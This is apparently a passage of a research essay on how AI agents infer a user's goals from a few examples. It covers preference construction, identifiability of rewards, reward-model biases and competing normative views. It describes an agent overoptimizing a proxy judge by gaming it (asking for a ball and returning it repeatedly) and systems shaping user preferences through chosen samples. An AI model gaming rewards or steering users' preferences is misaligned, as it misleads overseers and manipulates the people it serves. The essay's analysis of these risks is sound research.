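Changes in political views may last longer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, gave people false feedback about their own answers on political issues in two experiments, the first with 140 people, and report lasting changes in their attitudes. Strandberg, Hall and Johansson (2014), in *Inducing Political Attitude Change and Shifted Voting Intentions During a General Election*, report that voting intentions also shifted.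 The effect may last because people can repeat a political argument to themselves and build on it, which they are unlikely to do with a stranger's face. However, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, accept that no such trick would make anyone prefer a death sentence.

These experiments are the best evidence that recording a preference can help create it. Each used a false record. Nobody would deliberately swap the new hire's marks, but a system could produce a false record by accident. Suppose it turns her three marks into the sentence "You want a negotiator who never repeats an offer" and asks her to confirm it. If she was really objecting to Alice's tone, then, much like Wu's workers, she sees a plausible account of her own choice and has little reason to doubt it.

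### Informing, anchoring and committing

Examples can change what a user wants in three ways. They can show her what is possible. The new hire may not know that an agent could offer to give up the hat in exchange for everything else, and may like the idea once she sees it. Examples can also anchor her judgment. If all her samples come from one greedy agent, as the samples did in Kwon and colleagues' pilot, a trivial concession may start to look generous. Finally, examples can commit her to a standard. Once she has marked a negotiation yes and explained why, she may keep to that standard because it is now hers.

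The developer who gave bad grades to match earlier ones was committed to those earlier grades. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet probably learned something, or was at least reminded of it. The developers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns are harder to classify. They may have learned that the strict rule was unrealistic, or they may have lowered their standard to whatever the model produced.

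An experiment could separate the three by splitting users into two groups. One group reads sample negotiations in which Alice changes her offer at most once, and the other reads samples in which she changes it at least four times. Each user then says how many changes make a negotiator versatile, and the first group will probably give a lower number. Next, each group reads the other's samples and answers again. In both groups, half the users mark the samples and the other half only read them.

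| Observation | If examples inform | If examples anchor | If examples commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups agree once both have read all the samples | Yes | No, the first samples still matter | No, among users who marked |
| The groups differ at first even if users only read | Yes | Yes | No |
| A false record of a user's own mark changes her answer | No | No | Yes |

Marking a sample also makes people read it more carefully, and the effect of careful reading could be mistaken for commitment. To rule this out, some users could mark the samples as they think a colleague would, which takes the same attention but doesn't record their own preference. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes a similar comparison by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, who had people make choices that were actually arbitrary. People came to like the chosen options more, but only if they believed that they, not a computer,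 had made the choice.

However, choosing without explaining why may change preferences only slightly. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports no significant change in 44 people's ratings after they made arbitrary choices between pictures of landscapes. The swap experiments found larger changes, but their participants usually had to explain their choices, and Johansson and colleagues couldn't say how much of the change came from explaining. This matters for short specifications because in Kwon and colleagues' simplest test, one example was enough only when it came with a reason. If a designer stopped asking for reasons so that users wouldn't commit themselves to their choices, that advantage would be lost.

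## How much of the learned goal comes from the user

Even if giving examples doesn't change what the new hire wants, and every mark she makes is correct, three marks leave most questions about versatility open. The language model has to resolve those questions before it can reward the agent, so part of the agent's goal comes from the model's existing assumptions about people.

### A hidden threshold

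In the Ultimatum Game, where a Responder accepts or refuses a share of some money, we can calculate how much uncertainty about a user's values remains after a few correct answers. Suppose a user accepts any offer above a certain share and refuses anything lower. The system doesn't know her threshold, so it starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It shows her random offers, and she correctly marks each one as acceptable or not.

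Each mark can narrow the range. If she refuses 20% and accepts 70%, her threshold must lie between them. After n marks, the interval that still contains her threshold has an average width, as a fraction of the whole range, of

2 / (n + 2)

The formula comes from treating the threshold as one more random point. Together with the n offers, it cuts the range into n + 2 gaps, which all have the same average length. The interval consists of the gaps just below and just above the threshold.

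The interval is therefore 67 percentage points wide on average after one mark, 40 after three and 17 after ten. The marks can't show where in the interval the threshold lies, although a reason given with a mark might. For the user who refused 20% and accepted 70%, any threshold between the two fits her marks. A system with no further assumptions might choose the midpoint, 45%, while a language model that had learned that most people settle for a third of the money might choose 33%.

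Testing accuracy on random offers can make this problem look small. After three marks, a system that chooses the midpoint misses the user's threshold by 10 points on average, so it judges about 90% of random new offers correctly. But a real opponent who learns the least that the agent will accept will offer exactly that. If the agent's threshold is 10 points too low, it will then accept an offer 10 points below the user's threshold in every game.

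A designer can do better by placing each offer in the middle of the remaining interval. Three marks then narrow the interval to 12.5 points.

### More marks from the same session

Now suppose the system's description of the offers affects the user's answers. She would normally accept anything above 40%, but the system tells her how much the other player keeps, which annoys her and raises her threshold to 50% for the session. Her marks are all consistent with the 50% threshold.

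The interval will still contain 40% only if no offer falls between 40% and 50%, because she now refuses offers in that range. Each random offer misses the range with probability 0.9, so all n offers miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Marks | Average width of the interval | Chance that it still contains 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 points | 90% |
| 3 | 40 points | 73% |
| 10 | 17 points | 35% |
| 30 | 6 points | 4% |

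After one mark, the system is so uncertain that a ten-point shift in the threshold hardly matters. After thirty, it will usually have found the shifted threshold to within a couple of points and ruled out the original one. Choosing the offers well only gets it to the wrong threshold sooner. Both methods reduce uncertainty but not *bias*, an error that always goes in the same direction.

The ten-point shift is invented for illustration. Real marks also contain random errors, which extra marks help average out. But with any shift that lasts a whole session, extra marks will narrow the interval around the wrong value, and the designer can't tell from the marks that this is happening.

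### What Bayes' rule adds to the marks

The same reasoning applies to goals that are harder to describe than a threshold. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a reward function R expresses what a user wants, given her marks:

P(R | marks) ∝ P(marks | R) × P(R)

The last term, the *prior*, is the probability the system assigns to R before it receives any marks. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is the probability of the marks if R were what she wanted. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

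Suppose the system is deciding whether a user wants at least 30% of the money or at least 60%, and its prior makes the first four times as likely. The user would refuse an offer of 20% in either case, so that refusal leaves the odds at four to one. Only an offer between 30% and 60% can change them. Three random offers all miss that range 34% of the time, and the system's choice then depends entirely on its prior.

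Bias from framing also enters the rule through the likelihood. If the question affects the answers, the likelihood should be P(marks | R, question). A system that leaves the question out will treat the question's effect as part of what the user wants.

Real language models don't necessarily follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested some small, older models on recommending flights. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one a simulated user preferred. The user gave fixed weights to departure time, duration, stops and price. Each weight had five possible values, which makes 625 combinations. Five choices among three flights have at most 243 possible outcomes, so even an ideal assistant can't always work out the user's weights.

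Without extra training, Google's Gemma 2 agreed with the ideal assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. It agreed 84% of the time after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, but only 69% after training on the user's true choices. One likely reason is that the user's true choice in an early round depends on tastes that nobody could have inferred yet, while the ideal assistant recommends what the evidence supports. Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted a different prior into the internal activity of the model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations, which partly changed what that model recommended.

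An untrained model may therefore start from a poor prior and also fail to update it properly. The reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* are another example. They mostly kept their predictions when the researchers reversed a user's labels, and simple changes to the prompt didn't fix the problem.

### Separating goals from errors

Calculating a likelihood requires a model of how people's preferences affect the marks they give. The usual model assumes that people pick better options more often and make random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn about preferences without assuming such a model.

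They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees π, in full and without error, and has to work out R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this is impossible, because for any reward, some planner would produce the same behaviour. The table shows four explanations of the new hire's marks.

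| What she wants | How she marks |
|---|---|
| Versatile negotiators | She says yes to what she wants |
| Stubborn negotiators | She says yes to the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
| To give exactly these marks | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

All four predict the same marks on every negotiation she could see, so collecting more marks wouldn't help. More marks wouldn't help with the shifted threshold either, because a user who accepts offers above 50% could have a threshold of 50% and no bias, a threshold of 40% that the question raised by ten points, or a threshold of 60% that it lowered by ten.

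Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help the observer either. An explanation such as "she wants nothing and follows a fixed habit" is hardly more complex than a bare description of her behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the way she pursues it, as in the table's second row, also adds almost nothing. The explanation people would find reasonable also has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, for anchoring, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers affect the price of chocolate more than that of wine.

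This part of their argument is weaker because they prove that the strange explanations are simple but argue only informally that the reasonable one is more complex. Human behaviour is so complicated that a reasonable account of people's goals and mistakes might be the shortest way to generate it. Even so, the explanation with everything reversed would be about as short, and an agent that acted on it would do the opposite of what the user wanted.

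People nevertheless work out each other's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, for example that someone who keeps choosing tea probably likes it. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be enough to infer a person's goals.

### How far modest assumptions help

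In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this hope with simulated people who moved around a grid of good and bad squares. Some, for example, were overconfident about where a move would take them, and others looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn both the biases and the rewards.

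The researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way across similar tasks. With only that assumption, someone who always pursues a goal looks the same as someone who always avoids its opposite. So they also assumed either that people come close to achieving their goals or that the observer already knows the goals in some of the tasks.

Learning a person's biases could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong biases. But the neural network was an imprecise model of planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a more specific approach that assumes a model of how drivers direct their attention. The approach could infer some biases from simulated driving, but had more trouble identifying a tendency to ignore parked cars, which might matter more.

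Knowing a user's goal in some tasks could help a system that learns from examples correct for her errors. A designer could tell the new hire to mark some negotiations for a goal the designer had chosen, see how her marks departed from it, and correct for that when she marked negotiations for her own goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game shows how much an assigned goal can reveal. But she may not make the same errors with an assigned goal as with her own, and Shah and colleagues themselves expect people's biases to differ between tasks.

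Language models may need less help because they are trained on so much writing about people. In *Learning human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which someone labels a few cases for a system, for example by telling it that anchoring is a bias. The system then understands what people mean by "preference" and "bias", and can learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, a follow-up post, adds that normative assumptions can be much simpler than the goals they help uncover. For instance, if a program's code had a clearly separate reward function, a short set of instructions could find it, however complicated the function was.

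In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Armstrong notes that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. Someone who pays more for wine after seeing a high number behaves much like someone who pays more for it in a handsome bottle. We call the first a bias and the second a taste, but the purchases alone don't show which is which. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias may affect one more than the other. The comparison could reveal a bias, but as with choices and prices for gambles, someone still has to decide which answer to trust.

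This makes a model's assumptions about people hard to judge. Kwon and colleagues attribute the success of their method partly to a language model's "commonsense priors about human behavior". They are surely right, because without such assumptions three marks from the new hire would be compatible with almost any goal. The practical question is whether those assumptions fit her.

### Love, freedom and the typical user

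Some of these assumptions come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

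Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama scored words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and those built on Gemma scored words about relationships higher. The Llama and Gemma models already differed in this way before any reward training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many comparisons.

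One clear instruction might be enough for the new hire to override such a leaning. She would not need 100,000 examples, because examples in a prompt work differently from training data. But she would have to know about the leaning first. Given the same three marks, one judge might think that a versatile negotiator gives up points to keep Bob happy, and another that she changes tactics to win more, and both views would be consistent with the marks.

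Assumptions can also come from other users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) treats each new user's preferences as a random draw from a population of users. Cai and colleagues' method similarly starts with weights learned from other users. This approach is efficient for typical users but riskier for unusual ones.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out who loses when a system fills in the gaps this way. In their model, users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each of a user's tastes has some probability of differing from the group's. Suppose 70% of users are in the larger group and tastes differ from the group's 10% of the time. A system that asks nothing should always guess the larger group's tastes. It will be right 90% of the time for that group and 10% of the time for the smaller one.

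Asking one question makes a large difference. If the system guesses the user's group from the answer, it is right about the remaining tastes 82% of the time for both groups. The larger group does slightly worse than before, because some of its members answer atypically and the system puts them in the wrong group. With three questions, the figure rises to 88% for both. Park and colleagues find that asking no questions is sometimes best for users on average, because answering takes effort. A designer who cares about the worst-served users should ask more.

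Tests of real models show a similar bias towards typical answers. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models predict how 1,000 people had answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The models received either no information about the person, a short profile with details such as age and education, or a conversation. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual answers, and counted how often the predictions were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. The answers of another real person from the same group would be closer about half the time.

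| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Closer to group centre, profile | Closer to group centre, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% |

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. If all you know about a person is her age, education and a few similar facts, the best guess is usually close to the centre of her group. A model that always guessed the exact centre would score 100% on this measure. The smallest Qwen model's result is more worrying, because the profile made its predictions less accurate while moving most of them closer to the centre.

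The results for conversations are also less encouraging than they look. Another model had simulated most of the conversations from the same profiles, so they probably contained little extra information about each person. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to between 0.54 and 0.57 when it was given these conversations, and its predictions moved away from the group without getting closer to the individual. The pull towards the centre also weakened in three of four models when the researchers used 80 real conversations from PRISM.

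Asking a model what it assumes about a user may not reveal its assumptions. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes conversations that contained stereotypes about a group, although the users never gave demographic information. The models' internal representations of the user shifted significantly, but when the researchers asked directly about the user's demographics, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. Assumptions can also go unnoticed because they look like neutral defaults. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of systems that respond to speech, most models gave more adult-like answers when nobody specified a style.

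### Training against five graded examples

A small difference between the model's assumptions and the user's goal can grow during training. *Overoptimization* means training so hard on a proxy reward that the agent's score rises while it gets worse at the real goal. Suppose the new hire's judge gives a 1 whenever Alice changes her offer. Early in training, most agents that change their offers are compromising, so the reward helps. Later, an agent may learn to earn the same reward by asking for a ball, giving it back and asking for it again.

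Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, express the early stage as an approximation:

change in real score ≈ η × E[R × A]

Here R is the real score of a response, A is how far the proxy rates it above or below other responses to the same prompt, η is the size of the training step, and E is the average over the responses the agent currently writes. If the proxy tends to give higher ratings to responses that are really better, the average is positive and training helps. But each step changes what the agent writes. The examples came from its early behaviour, so as it moves away from that, more of the reward depends on the judge's own assumptions.

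Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories. Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, played the human expert whose standards the stories should meet. A copy of the small model judged the stories during training. In one version, the judge's prompt included five stories the expert had graded, with the expert's full comments. In another, the prompt included a rubric the expert had written after seeing ten graded stories.

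Training against the five examples led to overoptimization sooner than training against the rubrics. Poorly chosen examples don't explain this, since the researchers tried many sets and kept those that produced judgments closest to the expert's on 800 other stories. Some matched the expert well at the start, but training against them still led to overoptimization. When the researchers later replaced the examples with newly graded stories, the match barely improved.

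The rubrics closed as much as 35% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained directly on the expert's grades, compared with 8% for a judge with neither rubric nor examples. The comparison favoured the rubrics somewhat, because the expert based them on twice as many stories and had seen the small model's grading mistakes. A rubric may still have an advantage, because it lists the features that matter, while a judge given only examples has to infer them.

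Another experiment had the opposite result. When Ye and Benton gave the judge separate examples for each story topic, as few as two each, training closed about 35% of the gap. Separate rubrics for each topic achieved very little. Examples may therefore work well when they closely resemble the case being judged. But this took about 5,000 expert judgments in all, far more than a user would supply. In a second task, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research, neither kind of topic-specific prompt helped.

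Retraining the judge on thousands of the expert's written judgments worked much better, closing 80% to 100% of the gap. A judge trained on the expert's scores alone was much easier to overoptimize, even with as much data. This suggests that the expert's reasons contained information about its standards that the scores did not.

The experiment used only two tasks and one or two training runs per method, so the ranking of methods could change. Using a model as the expert also made the experiment easier in one respect than learning from a person. Claude Opus's grades for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, but its standards didn't drift as it read more stories. Overoptimization still happened. If a person's standards had shifted while she graded the five examples, the agent would have trained towards the shifted standards from the start, even with a judge that matched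 her grades perfectly.

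## Whether a constructed preference should count as the user's goal

An agent that trains towards a user's shifted standards makes a mistake only if it should have followed her earlier ones. Psychology can't establish that it should have, because evidence about where a preference came from doesn't settle whether anyone should act on it.

A long-standing preference can have a worse origin than a new one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how much they speak up for themselves. Suppose the new hire has long wanted to be accommodating because adults scolded her as a girl for asking for more. That preference existed before anyone showed her a sample negotiation, but it may be a poor guide to how she should negotiate her salary.

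Constructing a preference becomes a problem when a different question would have produced the opposite answer. Suppose the new hire reads three negotiations by tough agents and asks for a tough one. A month later, the same system shows her three by courteous agents, and she asks for a courteous one. She is sincere both times, and nothing else has changed. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what gives a preference its authority, and they have proposed at least five ways to treat such a user.

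### Taking her at her word

One answer is to follow her most recent instruction, which here is to bargain courteously. The negotiation is hers, she will live with the result, and she can change the instruction. These reasons hold whether or not she had the preference beforehand. Similarly, a waiter should bring the dish a diner ordered even if the diner picked it almost at random.

Sugden bases an economic theory on a similar idea. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace utilitarianism, the view that policies should be judged by how well off they make people, with contractarianism, the search for arrangements that each person could accept from her own point of view. People can value the freedom to choose even if their choices never form a consistent ranking.

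OpenAI takes a more qualified position in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI treats a person's instructions as usually the clearest sign of what she values. But instructions can mislead, so the model should try to understand what people want instead of following their instructions literally, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

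Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgment with its own. If the model expects a user to regret sending an angry email, it can raise the point and help her think, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that it values human autonomy, and that the company would be settling moral questions for everyone if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society.

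The revision also covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that remembered last month's request for toughness could therefore mention it to the new hire before acting on her request for courtesy, and it would bargain courteously if she still wanted that.

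The problem with this position is that a system that selects the user's samples influences her before she speaks. OpenAI's warning only covers overriding her afterward. If the system showed her only tough agents, deferring to her request for toughness partly means deferring to the system's own selection.

Her freedom to revise the instruction also protects her less than it seems to. She will probably negotiate this salary only once, and by the time she regrets how her agent behaved, her manager will have formed an opinion of her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec offer little guidance in difficult cases because several considerations already settle their answers. The angry email seems to be such an example, since most people can predict the regret. But the new hire might be equally content with either agent afterwards, in which case the model would have no regret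 to warn her about.

### What she would choose without error

Economists have a more ambitious method, *preference purification*. They treat a person's inconsistent decisions as mistakes, then reconstruct the preferences that person would have acted on without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, take the name from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised this approach in *Nudge*, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

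Some mistakes suit this treatment well. Infante and colleagues mention energy suppliers that sell the same product under complicated tariffs. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Similarly, if the new hire marked a negotiation "yes" because she confused Alice with Bob, nobody should hold her to that mark.

In other cases there is no such objective ranking. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to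 pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Here too, we can't tell whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

The new hire's case resembles the mug and the snack more than the energy tariff. If she had everything on Thaler and Sunstein's list, she would know what each agent was likely to earn her and how her manager would probably react, and she would overlook nothing. She would still have to decide how much salary to give up for goodwill, because none of these improvements determines that.

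Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies on the implicit assumption that an "inner rational agent" already knows the rate but is trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's distortions in detail, but they take the agent's rationality for granted and offer no psychology to explain it. If no such agent exists, there may be no error-free preference to recover.

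In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, a cafeteria's customers tend to choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that these customers have no firm preferences for the cafeteria's director to follow, so the director should arrange the food to make them better off. But Thaler and Sunstein also want people to be better off "as judged by themselves". If the customers' judgments depend on the display too, the director needs some further reason to trust one judgment over another.

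Defenders reply that purification doesn't require a rational agent inside the person. Infante and colleagues, replying to Hausman in *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases a defence of purification on *structural rationality*, which philosophers usually understand as coherence among a person's attitudes, as opposed to the quality of her reasoning. On this account, a purified preference is one that would fit with the person's other desires and beliefs, whether or not any part of her already holds it.

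This is a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent. It could even settle the new hire's case if she disliked confrontation everywhere else in her life, because courtesy would then fit her other attitudes better. But if she admires both firmness and tact, "always be tough" and "always be courteous" could be equally coherent, and purifying her preferences would leave the designer with two different goals.

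### Choices that hold in every frame

Two appealing principles conflict in the new hire's case. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* classifies economists' proposals for inferring which preferences should count from what people do, according to the principle each proposal uses. *Consumer sovereignty* gives authority to people's own choices, while *normative context-independence* requires the preference that counts to stay the same in every context. If her choices change with the samples, holding her to a single preference means overruling some of them.

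Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose to respect choices where they agree and accept ambiguity where they conflict. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect anyone's evaluation of the options. Examples include an anchor, the choice of default and the way someone presents the options. They then define an *unambiguous choice relation*, P*:

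x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose the new hire can have a tough agent, a courteous one or an insulting one. She never chooses the insulting agent when either of the others is available, whichever samples she has read, so both rank above it. Neither of those two ranks above the other, because which of them she chooses depends on the samples she has read.

Usefully, this relation never runs in a circle. If x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x, a user offered all three couldn't choose any of them, because an option ranked above it would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that a person facing any finite set of options is willing to choose at least one, so the circle is impossible. Even a user whose pairwise choices are circular therefore has a P* that isn't, although it may leave many of her options unranked.

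Applying the rule means deciding what counts as an ancillary condition, d. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. Anything that stays the same whoever chooses, such as a car's colour, belongs to the option, while anything about the act of choosing that changes with the chooser belongs to d. By this test, an agent's courtesy is part of the option, and the samples the new hire happened to read are part of the condition.

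But the samples may also have taught her something. If she learned from the tough ones that employers rarely withdraw an offer, she had different information when she chose the second time. Bernheim and Rangel treat the information a person has as part of what defines her options, so her two answers would be to different questions and would not conflict. To use the rule to judge whether her choices conflict, the designer has to know whether the samples informed her or anchored her, and her marks alone don't show this.

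The rule also produces its clearest rankings when the designer has gathered the least evidence. If the new hire had read only the tough samples, no second answer would conflict with the first, and P* would rank the tough agent on top. A designer could include the choices the new hire would have made after reading other samples, but would then have to predict or collect them.

Even with both answers, the rule excludes only the insulting agent and doesn't choose among the rest. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and it may be the most accurate description available for a user whose goal really is unsettled, but an agent still has to use some tone with the manager.

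### Building the preference well

If studying the user more closely can't reveal the right answer, perhaps the designer should help her work one out. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic proposed this in *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), which criticised contingent valuation, a method where researchers ask the public how much they would pay to protect a wetland, for example. Most people care about wetlands but have never put a price on one. Gregory and colleagues wanted researchers to act more like architects, helping people build a value they can defend, than like archaeologists uncovering a buried one. Participants would first work out which features of the environment matter, then how much weight each deserves, and only later what the total is worth in money.

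In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if people construct their values during a survey, survey designers need a "building code". They described faults that can occur at each stage of construction and offered guidelines for avoiding them. But people who construct their preferences carefully can still reach different ones, just as builders who follow the same code can build very different houses.

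A building code for the new hire might require her to say what she wants from the job before she reads anything, and then to read samples of both tough and courteous agents, including some in which each kind fails. The designer would also state the trade-off in terms she could weigh, for instance that tough agents win an extra $3,000 on average but annoy one manager in five. If she then asked for toughness, there would be more reason to follow that request than either of her earlier ones, even though she had constructed it in half an hour.

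Even a careful procedure could leave the user swayed by whichever samples she saw first. Supporters of a building code for preferences can accept this, since two different preferences may both be soundly constructed, and either will do. They have more difficulty explaining who should write the code. A designer who includes annoyed managers in the comparison but leaves out colleagues who are paid less has already shaped the user's answer. The range of samples also affects what looks balanced, since adding samples of an insulting agent would make the tough agent look moderate.

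Longer conversations also take time and effort. MacLean asked physicians to have them about serious treatments, and a decision about salary probably justifies one too. But a user who wants help selling a second-hand lamp might reasonably prefer to give three quick marks and accept an arbitrary answer.

### Governing how preferences change

The approaches so far treat the user's preference as something to settle once. An agent that works for her for years will keep influencing her, so Kanwal and Tran want designers to control how her preferences develop. They assume that preferences have layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of her identity, and broad values. Their model describes how these change together with her surroundings and beliefs:

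(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ is her preferences in all their layers, and b is her beliefs about the world. The AI's action is a, and m is the *interaction structure*, meaning how the system presents information and asks for input. In the equation, all of these at time t affect the probabilities of the world's state, her preferences and her beliefs at the next step. Unlike the ordinary choice model, this one has a term for the question. The three samples are part of m, and they can change θ.

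The system aims at her well-being over the whole period, which nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran therefore add five constraints, which they call *meta-preferences*:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not create too much conflict between layers, such as a tough agent that serves her wish for money but offends her sense of who she is.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, she should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
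- **Bounded influence:** the system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The last of these matters in practice for the new hire. An agent that starts courteously can become firm in the next round more easily than one that starts with threats can become charming. So if the system can't tell which she wants, it has a reason to start courteously even without reconciling her two answers.

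Bounded influence is the main protection against manipulation. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences she would be expected to have under the system's policy π with those she would be expected to have under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E under π [θₜ], E under π₀ [θₜ])

The function d measures distance. The system must keep Δ(t) below a limit at every step and its sum over all steps within a budget. A shift that lasts therefore uses more of the budget than one that fades.

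Suppose we could score her wish for toughness from 0 to 10, and it would be 5 if she read no samples, 8 after only tough ones and 2 after only courteous ones. If the limit is 2 points from her score with no samples, both sets exceed it. If the baseline is instead a human career adviser who would have brought her to 7, the tough samples are within the limit, 1 point away, and the courteous ones are 5 points away. The choice of baseline can therefore change whether a set of samples exceeds the limit. Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open and suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education.

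The formula also misses shifts that cancel out. If a system tossed a coin to decide which set to show, the average preference would be 5, the same as the baseline, so Δ would be zero even though every user moved 3 points. Averaging the distance each user moved, regardless of direction, would detect these shifts.

Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, because the system has helped to shape the person who looks back. If the new hire learns to admire toughness during a year with a tough agent, she will endorse that year. Limits on the system's influence reduce this problem but don't remove it.

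Kanwal and Tran build on *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), in which Micah Carroll and colleagues treated the user's reward function as something an agent's actions can change. Carroll and colleagues found that existing methods favour what a person wants at different times in her life. Imitating her demonstrations favours what she wanted early on, while RLHF favours her later judgments of what happened. A system that trains on three marks favours what she wanted in the few minutes after she read the samples.

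One cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues considered accepts a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction by every reward function the person might have. With invented scores, the new hire's options might look like this:

| Agent | Score by her tough standard | Score by her courteous standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Tough | 5 | −2 |
| Courteous | −1 | 4 |
| Firm but polite | 2 | 2 |

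The firm but polite agent passes, and a sensible friend would probably suggest it. If nobody could build one, only the option of having no agent would pass. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so in practice the rule would often favour doing nothing. Any less cautious rule requires a view about which changes in a person are improvements.

They acknowledge that much remains undecided, including how to measure the layers and where to set the limits. They also concede that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction or discrimination. The accommodating new hire may be such a case, since protecting her from influence would also preserve the effects of those childhood scoldings. They think a system whose influence is slight and brief may not need such a framework. That exception probably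 covers an agent that negotiates one salary, but not an assistant that handles her disagreements for ten years.

### Reasons and roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Carroll, argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They propose aligning an AI with the standards appropriate to its social role rather than with preferences, and they argue that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

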